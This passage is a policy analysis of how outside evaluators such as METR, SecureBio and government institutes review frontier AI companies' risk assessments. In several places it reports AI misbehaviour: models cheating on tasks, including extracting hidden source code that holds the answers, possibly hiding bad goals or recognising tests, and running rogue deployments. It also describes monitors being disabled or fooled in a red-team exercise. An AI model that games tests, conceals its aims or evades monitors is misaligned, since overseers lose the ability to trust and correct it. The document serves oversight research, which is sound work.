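OpenAI's staff tried the attack themselves, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained gpt-oss on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High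 threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other models with downloadable weights. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The argument works only if the attack was about as good as a real one. If OpenAI's staff had chosen poor training tasks or stopped too early, gpt-oss would have looked safer than it was. An outside laboratory could have checked this by mounting its own attack, but few organisations other than the big AI companies have the equipment and skills. OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results. OpenAI says that over several weeks it shared details of the training and records of the model's attempts at the tests, and that the assessors sent back structured recommendations.

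OpenAI changed the final training process because of the outside assessors' comments. It does not say how many recommendations they made, but it says it recorded the ones it adopted in the paper and the system card, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is good practice, because readers can judge whether a rejected suggestion would have mattered. The review was also well timed, because OpenAI could still have withheld the weights. But the assessors worked from records of experiments they had not run, so they could criticise the design much more easily than they could notice a mistake in carrying it out.

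### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic gave its reviewers a much broader argument to examine. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, written in 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The company described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its RSP. The report considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

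METR worked on its review from 20 August to 28 October 2025. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below an autonomy threshold.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities. METR also used the checklist to ask whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If developers punish a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway.

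Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for specific details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the clearest case of an outside review leading a company to discover a mistake about its own model.

METR had less success checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, so Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review, and that person's account broadly matched the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. These checks probably would not have stopped a company from deliberately misleading its reviewer.

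METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR was still worried that the model might recognise tests, or conceal a bad motive without reasoning about it in writing.

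The published review covered only the last version of the report, so readers learned how many faults Anthropic had fixed but not what most of them were. METR changed this in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the 11 February draft and the revised 3 March report, and recommended that readers use the review of the draft. METR also worked much faster this time, submitting both reviews to Anthropic on 4 March, three weeks after it had started.

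According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text and a draft internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It was least convinced that Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

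Part of the problem was that models can often tell when a test scenario is artificial, and may behave better when they do. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the results. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, so the assessment may have missed worse misbehaviour too. While measuring how long a task the model could handle, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in quite the same way.

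Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had flaws and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in the other experiments. This reaction was sensible, and readers of Anthropic's results could not have had it without knowing about the flaws.

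Anthropic's revisions allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, but did not resolve its complaint that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

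### Sixteen answers

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and the same survey was central to that review. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, the field it understood best. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the model was far from able to automate the whole field.

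Anthropic could no longer show this with its automated tests, because its models had reached the top of most of them. It asked 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

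Anthropic then contacted the five participants who had given the higher answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. When METR looked into this, Anthropic acknowledged that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, but it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

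| Stage | Less than 50% chance | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, as Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, as METR would describe it | 15 | 0 | 1 |

One miscounted answer does not change the overall picture much. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same reassuring result, even though a 40% chance would not have supported the claim that the risk was very low.

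The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could only reduce the number of such answers. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also doubted that staff could judge the model's potential accurately, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

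Even a well-designed survey on this question would have left a gap in the argument. METR described how AI could dramatically speed up progress without fully automating research, by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it did in fields such as biology. METR thought this was likely, but wanted the company to argue for it.

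METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Its own testing of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A reviewer who had to approve the release in advance would have needed something better than the survey. METR said that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

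METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. One covered the Risk Report as it then stood, and the other took account of two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The first correction would make clear that one person had not directly answered the question, and the second would add "modest" to the description of the improvements that staff had to imagine.

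These corrections removed one significant issue and one minor issue from the second version, but left four significant and three minor ones. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate, but wouldn't make the survey better evidence. METR went further, suggesting that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording, and offer an answer such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

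The process was slow by the standards of AI development. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and published the Risk Report on 24 February. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, 73 days after the Risk Report and about three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review applied to.

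### One assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, a risk assessment that METR wrote itself, also came out in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff were using them and how fast each company was progressing.

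The report covers a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. This avoids a weakness of reviews tied to a product launch, which may come after months of internal use, or never happen if the company doesn't release the model.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In it, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

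METR disclosed that any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but a fifth could have taken part and withdrawn after seeing an unwelcome draft, so readers can't conclude anything from a company's absence from the report. METR offered this option because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and the option may have been needed to get them all to take part.

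The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged missing information in the report only when it considered that information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that the report omitted several interesting details supporting its main claims without saying so.

The need to preserve relationships with the companies also affected METR's own choices. It challenged redactions only when it thought the matter was fairly important. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little use for judging which is safest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Although leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary caution, METR attributed these omissions partly to its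 relationship with the companies, and readers cannot tell how much difference that made. METR stood by its conclusions and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

### Reviews since the summer of 2026

In August METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The investigation covered an event rather than a risk assessment, but it led to an argument about what outside reviewers should do. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about loss of control, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence and publishing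 as much of it as possible.

Cotra gave several reasons for publishing the evidence rather than just a verdict. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the discussion. Readers could also check the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for evaluators to get away with an overly friendly report. METR did not publish some of the material behind its Hugging Face investigation, such as the prompts it used, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them.

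The survey of 16 employees supports most of this argument. METR could not have learned how capable Opus 4.6 was just by pointing out the survey's flaws. It needed other evidence, some of which it had produced itself. But the case also shows that verification is useful when a company makes a precise claim. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR asked about the individual answers and found that this was inaccurate.

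Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the following day, gives its length as 186 pages. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but sounded less sure of it, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

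Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's October review of the misalignment section only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

METR had far more information for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic gave it data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR also interviewed staff.

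*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main findings of the assessment METR published with this review. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

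This range helps to explain why METR called it only "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's definition of a "dramatic acceleration" requires a doubling of the usual rate. METR's central estimate is very close to that, but its range extends from well below the threshold to well above it. Cotra, who was not part of the team, read METR's assessment alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic did seem to have crossed the threshold.

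The investigation also changed some of the reviewers' minds. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Anthropic reportedly activated part of the RSP two weeks later, but there is no public evidence that METR's findings led it to do so.

### Vetoes and redactions

METR usually disclosed the terms it worked under, which varied a good deal. For reviews where METR has given the dates, the table shows the time from the start of the review until METR finished it or sent it to the company for approval.

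| METR's work | Time taken | The company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 69 days | Review before publication, which METR understood to be for confidentiality | Made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 21 days | Redaction and a general veto | Had METR reword one minor issue |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 52 days | Redaction and a general veto | Made no changes |
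| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Unstated | Redaction of non-public information and silent exit, but no veto over the report | Removed some details |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Unstated | Redaction and a veto | Made no redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Unstated | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

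The reviews that METR published are, by definition, ones that Anthropic didn't veto, so they don't show whether it blocked any others. A better safeguard was that Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the two reviews in the spring of 2026, that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if the company had blocked publication. If a company had withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report, there would have been no similar public sign.

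METR said the veto existed because it and Anthropic were still testing the review process. It said it wanted to limit companies to redacting sensitive information. The terms for METR's embedded team at Anthropic come closer to that limit. Anthropic said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

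Redaction is harder to deal with because companies have good reasons for it. In the spring, METR could examine each of the five redactions in the public version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR thought that publishing the missing passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one of them. Anthropic had justified one redaction on grounds of public safety, and METR thought that "operational security" should also have been given as a reason. None of the hidden material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

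By November this had changed. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since rivals would want to know how a company has doubled its pace of research, but an outside scientist would need the same details to check METR's estimate. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers could see roughly what was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

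This falls some way short of the transparency that Cotra had called for in September. More access let METR reach a more important conclusion but also made that conclusion harder for anyone else to check. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted the ones made as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

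## What has been offered in place of independent audits?

In place of independent audits, AI companies have mostly offered tests by outside specialists, tests by government institutes, checks by their own staff, and certificates from commercial auditors. Together these give a fairly good picture of what a new model can do, a less complete one of how well its safeguards work, and very little information about whether the company has followed its safety framework. None of the outsiders involved can stop a release.

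### Outside testers before release

Contracted testers check a model's test results and often its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one of the best-documented recent examples. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after first getting access but only a week after receiving versions close to the final product. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

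OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards that customers get, including classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Another had the biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training to refuse. A "railfree" version had neither. By comparing these versions, testers can work out which safeguard is preventing dangerous answers.

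The model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Its score was only about three percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio found no sharp jump in biological ability overall.

The more important finding came from a SecureBio test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to their orders. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Ordinary users would not have noticed the weakness, because the classifiers blocked every request. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and a company may switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the first version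 would have refused almost none of these requests.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found a problem, the company fixed it before release, and SecureBio confirmed the fix. This is about as good a result as pre-release testing can produce, and SecureBio could not have done this with the public version alone.

METR (2026) had more trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a railfree version, the model's unedited chain of thought, advice on setting up its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report. METR does not say how long it had access.

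METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
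|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement had failed, so METR had to rely partly on scores from the company it was checking.

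### Who approves the findings

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also defended the arrangement as a way to test methods of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal relationship.

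OpenAI probably has the most control over the most revealing results. In the contract excerpts that it published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the public cannot use. OpenAI never releases its railfree versions, so those results stay confidential after launch unless it agrees otherwise, although under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years. SecureBio published several railfree scores, so if it worked under similar terms, OpenAI must have agreed to their publication. The contract's terms are also confidential, which makes it harder for testers to explain the limits on their work.

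In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations asked for better terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, says these evaluators should keep full editorial control. The terms METR accepted in June would not meet that condition.

Many readers will learn about outside tests only from a system card, and the developer decides how much space to give those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. In the chapter on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, OpenAI's own work takes up about 27 pages and UK AISI's about one. Apollo's section on alignment is less than a page long. Short summaries do little harm if the testers publish their own full reports, as SecureBio did.

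System cards also mention outsiders whose roles have little to do with review. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory biology tests. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, ran one, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. In another, OpenAI used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. These results were good test material because the model could not have seen them, but OpenAI ran that test and judged the result.

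### What testers cannot see from outside

Outside testers cannot run as many tests as a large developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. That is about 80 years on a single chip of the kind OpenAI used as its unit. Human experts and external testers also looked for gaps. Outsiders are more useful for finding attacks that the company's staff and software would miss, which is a good reason to use several teams that work in different ways.

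Outside evaluators also struggle to tell whether a model is hiding something. METR found the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol slightly reassuring because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would also have noticed something worse. If the next model shows less misbehaviour, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

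METR has tried working with that kind of access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a hostile model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty doing the same. Sending questions to a finished model could not have revealed either the weakness or the reason it was tolerable.

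### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 critics complained that AI companies were barely using the outside evaluators available to them. Some thought the companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of skilled testers. METR's record supports the complaint. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluations between the March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude and the August 2024 report on GPT-4o. By August the public had been using GPT-4o for almost three months.

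Since August 2024, METR has listed 11 evaluations done in partnership with a developer and three evaluations of Chinese models done without the developers' involvement. It takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. All the partnerships involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the list contains no evidence of a similar change at Meta or xAI.

Only two of the 11 date from 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than checks on one model at release, and it has put much of its effort into them. The low number therefore does not mean that companies have become less willing.

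OpenAI and Anthropic now give outside testers versions of their models with fewer safeguards, sometimes let them see the model's reasoning, and involve them early enough that the company can fix the problems they find. The old complaint about access and timing is therefore out of date for these two companies. A fairer one is that the companies still choose the testers and set the schedule, and that some can stop testers from publishing.

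### Government testers

Government institutes examine much the same things as contracted testers, but they know more about national security threats. They also do not depend on developers for business, so developers have less influence over their conclusions. Developers still control the institutes' access unless the law provides otherwise.

For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute built a practice network called Zero Energy, modelled on a company's systems. Designers of such networks often plant a weakness for the attacker to find. The institute planted none and had the design reviewed for security, so a model had to discover a route that nobody had put there on purpose. Both Astra models succeeded. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and the result is good independent evidence that the rating was not too high.

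UK AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but the public could not have used them beforehand to judge whether the release was wise.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it was to work roughly as follows:

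1. Several agencies, including NIST and the White House science office, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers could then give the government access for 30 days before release, and give certain operators of critical infrastructure limited early access.

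An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump cancelled a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order forbids agencies to require licences or advance approval for AI products. Under the scheme, government testers who found something alarming could therefore warn the developer but could not delay the launch.

A month is probably long enough for many computer-based tests, since SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days. It is much too short for a study in which people try to do laboratory work with a model's help. By the time Anthropic had results from one such trial, more powerful models had appeared. But the order is mainly about cyberattacks, for which these trials matter less, so the cut from 90 days may have done less harm than it seems.

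The scheme's purpose is a bigger limitation. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a White House statement that companies would share models to help secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own defences. The White House added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Using early access to find and fix vulnerabilities in government networks is sensible, but it differs from an audit because a government can do it without checking whether the developer's risk assessment was sound.

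Companies publicly welcomed the order, but OpenAI soon objected to one of its likely effects. When it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI called giving the government access first a short-term step and wrote that this should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. This argument has some merit because a model that can find security holes can also help close them. But it would apply to almost any testing before release, and it is weaker if defenders get access during the testing period, as is planned for some of them under the order.

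Others worried that a government tester, though free of the company's control, might have interests of its own. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but said it would give the NSA's director too much discretion over which models qualify. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

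By September the administration had a framework for the scheme but had not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Trump on 9 September with 27 other organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages, but wanted it to release the standards and explain how the process works, partly because Congress was considering its own rules. They also feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

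There are good reasons to keep specific tests secret, since a list of the government's questions on network attacks would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass. It is much harder to see how publishing who conducts the tests, what they cover and whether anyone has to respond to the results would be dangerous. Without those facts, the public cannot tell whether officials spent a month testing a model thoroughly or had access for a month but little time to use it.

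### Checks by the companies' own staff

Internal reviewers can examine more than any outsider can. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, usually don't need a confidentiality agreement or a special version of the model. But they answer to the leadership of a company that wants to release the product.

Anthropic has its own staff criticise its risk assessments, and has gone further than OpenAI in showing such criticism to outsiders. In the spring, METR drew on Anthropic's internal critique of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report a second time, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An internal critique is more credible if the staff writing it know that an outsider will read it, because a soft review could embarrass them.

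Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which can catch factual mistakes that a small committee would miss. For example, the survey participant whose answer Anthropic misreported in February could have pointed out the mistake after reading the passage. But this falls short of a review, since most of the 200 presumably have other work to do and many would benefit financially from the company's success.

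Staff reporting channels are the substitute most relevant to compliance. Anthropic (2025) describes three: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety commitments under the RSP. An engineer who knows that a team skipped a required test could use the third. Such a channel costs very little to run and may reveal problems that no scheduled review would find, but it depends on somebody noticing a violation and recognising it as one. An absence of reports could mean that the company followed every rule, or that its staff didn't know the rules well enough to see that it had broken one.

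A more systematic option is an internal audit function like the one Microsoft mentions in its framework. Most large listed companies and banks have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work at an AI developer. The auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety committee.

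Gomez and colleagues find that these three kinds of audit differ greatly in cost and in how long the results stay useful. An audit of a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a launch, and goes out of date as people discover new attacks. By their figures, developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of this kind would miss two or three releases. An audit of decision-making costs less and lasts longer, because committees and their powers change slowly. It is also much closer to a compliance review.

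A company that would never let an outside firm read its training code might let its own internal auditors read it. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which an employee, the chief audit executive, runs internal audit and brings in outside specialists, who see only what they need. This seems a sensible compromise, and a company could start on it before anyone agrees on a standard for AI audits. But the auditors would still report to the company's board, and the public would usually see none of their work.

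### Certificates

ISO 42001 and SOC 2 come closer in form to an independent audit than anything else companies have offered. An outside firm checks non-public evidence against written criteria and signs the result, but the criteria have little to do with catastrophic risk.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use and development of AI. To certify a company, an auditor first reads its documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. For example, the auditor might choose a product and ask for its risk assessment, the name of the person responsible, and proof that someone followed up on the problems the assessment identified. The company must also audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct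 failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

ISO 42001 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. The company decides which risks matter to it and how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks that it followed an orderly process. An auditor could properly certify a developer whose tests for help with biological weapons were far too easy, provided the developer had planned the tests, recorded the results and reviewed them on time. Anthropic presents its ISO 42001 certificate as part of an effort to obtain "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The certificate does validate the company's general routines for managing AI risk, but it does not show that the RSP's thresholds are in the right place or that the company has kept to them.

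SOC 2, a type of report designed by the American accounting profession, is narrower and more concrete. It covers how well a company protects a service and the data in it. The company describes the system and its controls, and an accounting firm tests them against set criteria. Security is always included, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while the more demanding Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might check how soon a sample of people who left the company in that period lost access to its systems.

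These checks have some bearing on catastrophic risk, since a former employee whose password still works could steal a model's weights. But the company chooses which system the report covers, and a report on its product for business customers might leave out the research computers that hold its unreleased models. A SOC 2 auditor also has no reason to query the model. Nor do the criteria require a company to withstand the most capable state hackers, which nobody can yet do, according to the RAND report that Anthropic cited.

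### Do the substitutes add up to an audit?

The table shows which of the five objects of review each substitute normally covers.

| Substitute | Test results | Safeguards | Argument about risk | Compliance with the framework | The framework itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testing | Yes | Often | Rarely | No | No |
| Government testing | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Internal review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
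| Staff reporting channels | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up | If someone speaks up |
| ISO 42001 | No | No | Only whether the company has a process | Only where it overlaps with the standard | No |
| SOC 2 | No | Security controls only | No | No | No |

A company could argue from this that its substitutes already cover much of what an audit would. Outside specialists test the models, accountants test the security, and the company's own reviewers, who have the best access, cover the rest. Each group works within its expertise, whereas a single auditor would have to understand virology, network security and corporate records. The arrangement is also fast. SecureBio reported the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra four days after it got access, and OpenAI fixed them before the launch. METR's more thorough reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments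 arrived weeks or months after the models went on sale. If the purpose is to make the next release safer, a quick test may do more good than a thorough audit that comes too late.

This argument is strong for test results. If OpenAI had kept its 2023 promise by having auditors review only its methods, the auditors might have learned less about GPT-6.2 Astra than SecureBio did. The argument is weaker for the other columns, where the "yes" entries are for the company's own staff.

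Relying on outside testing also assumes that companies act on what testers tell them, and the public evidence that they do is poor. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk in a particular model or developer. For 154 of these (86%), it found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. It found some effect on policy for 40 of a larger group of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

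These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing, because a measure counted as a response only if the company had made it public and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would have counted as not responding. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would count only if OpenAI itself had described it and credited SecureBio. SecureBio's own account would not be enough. But an audit is partly meant to save the public from having to guess whether a company has acted. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as drugs, transport and finance, and conclude that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs.

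A long list of testers may also make a company look more closely supervised than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

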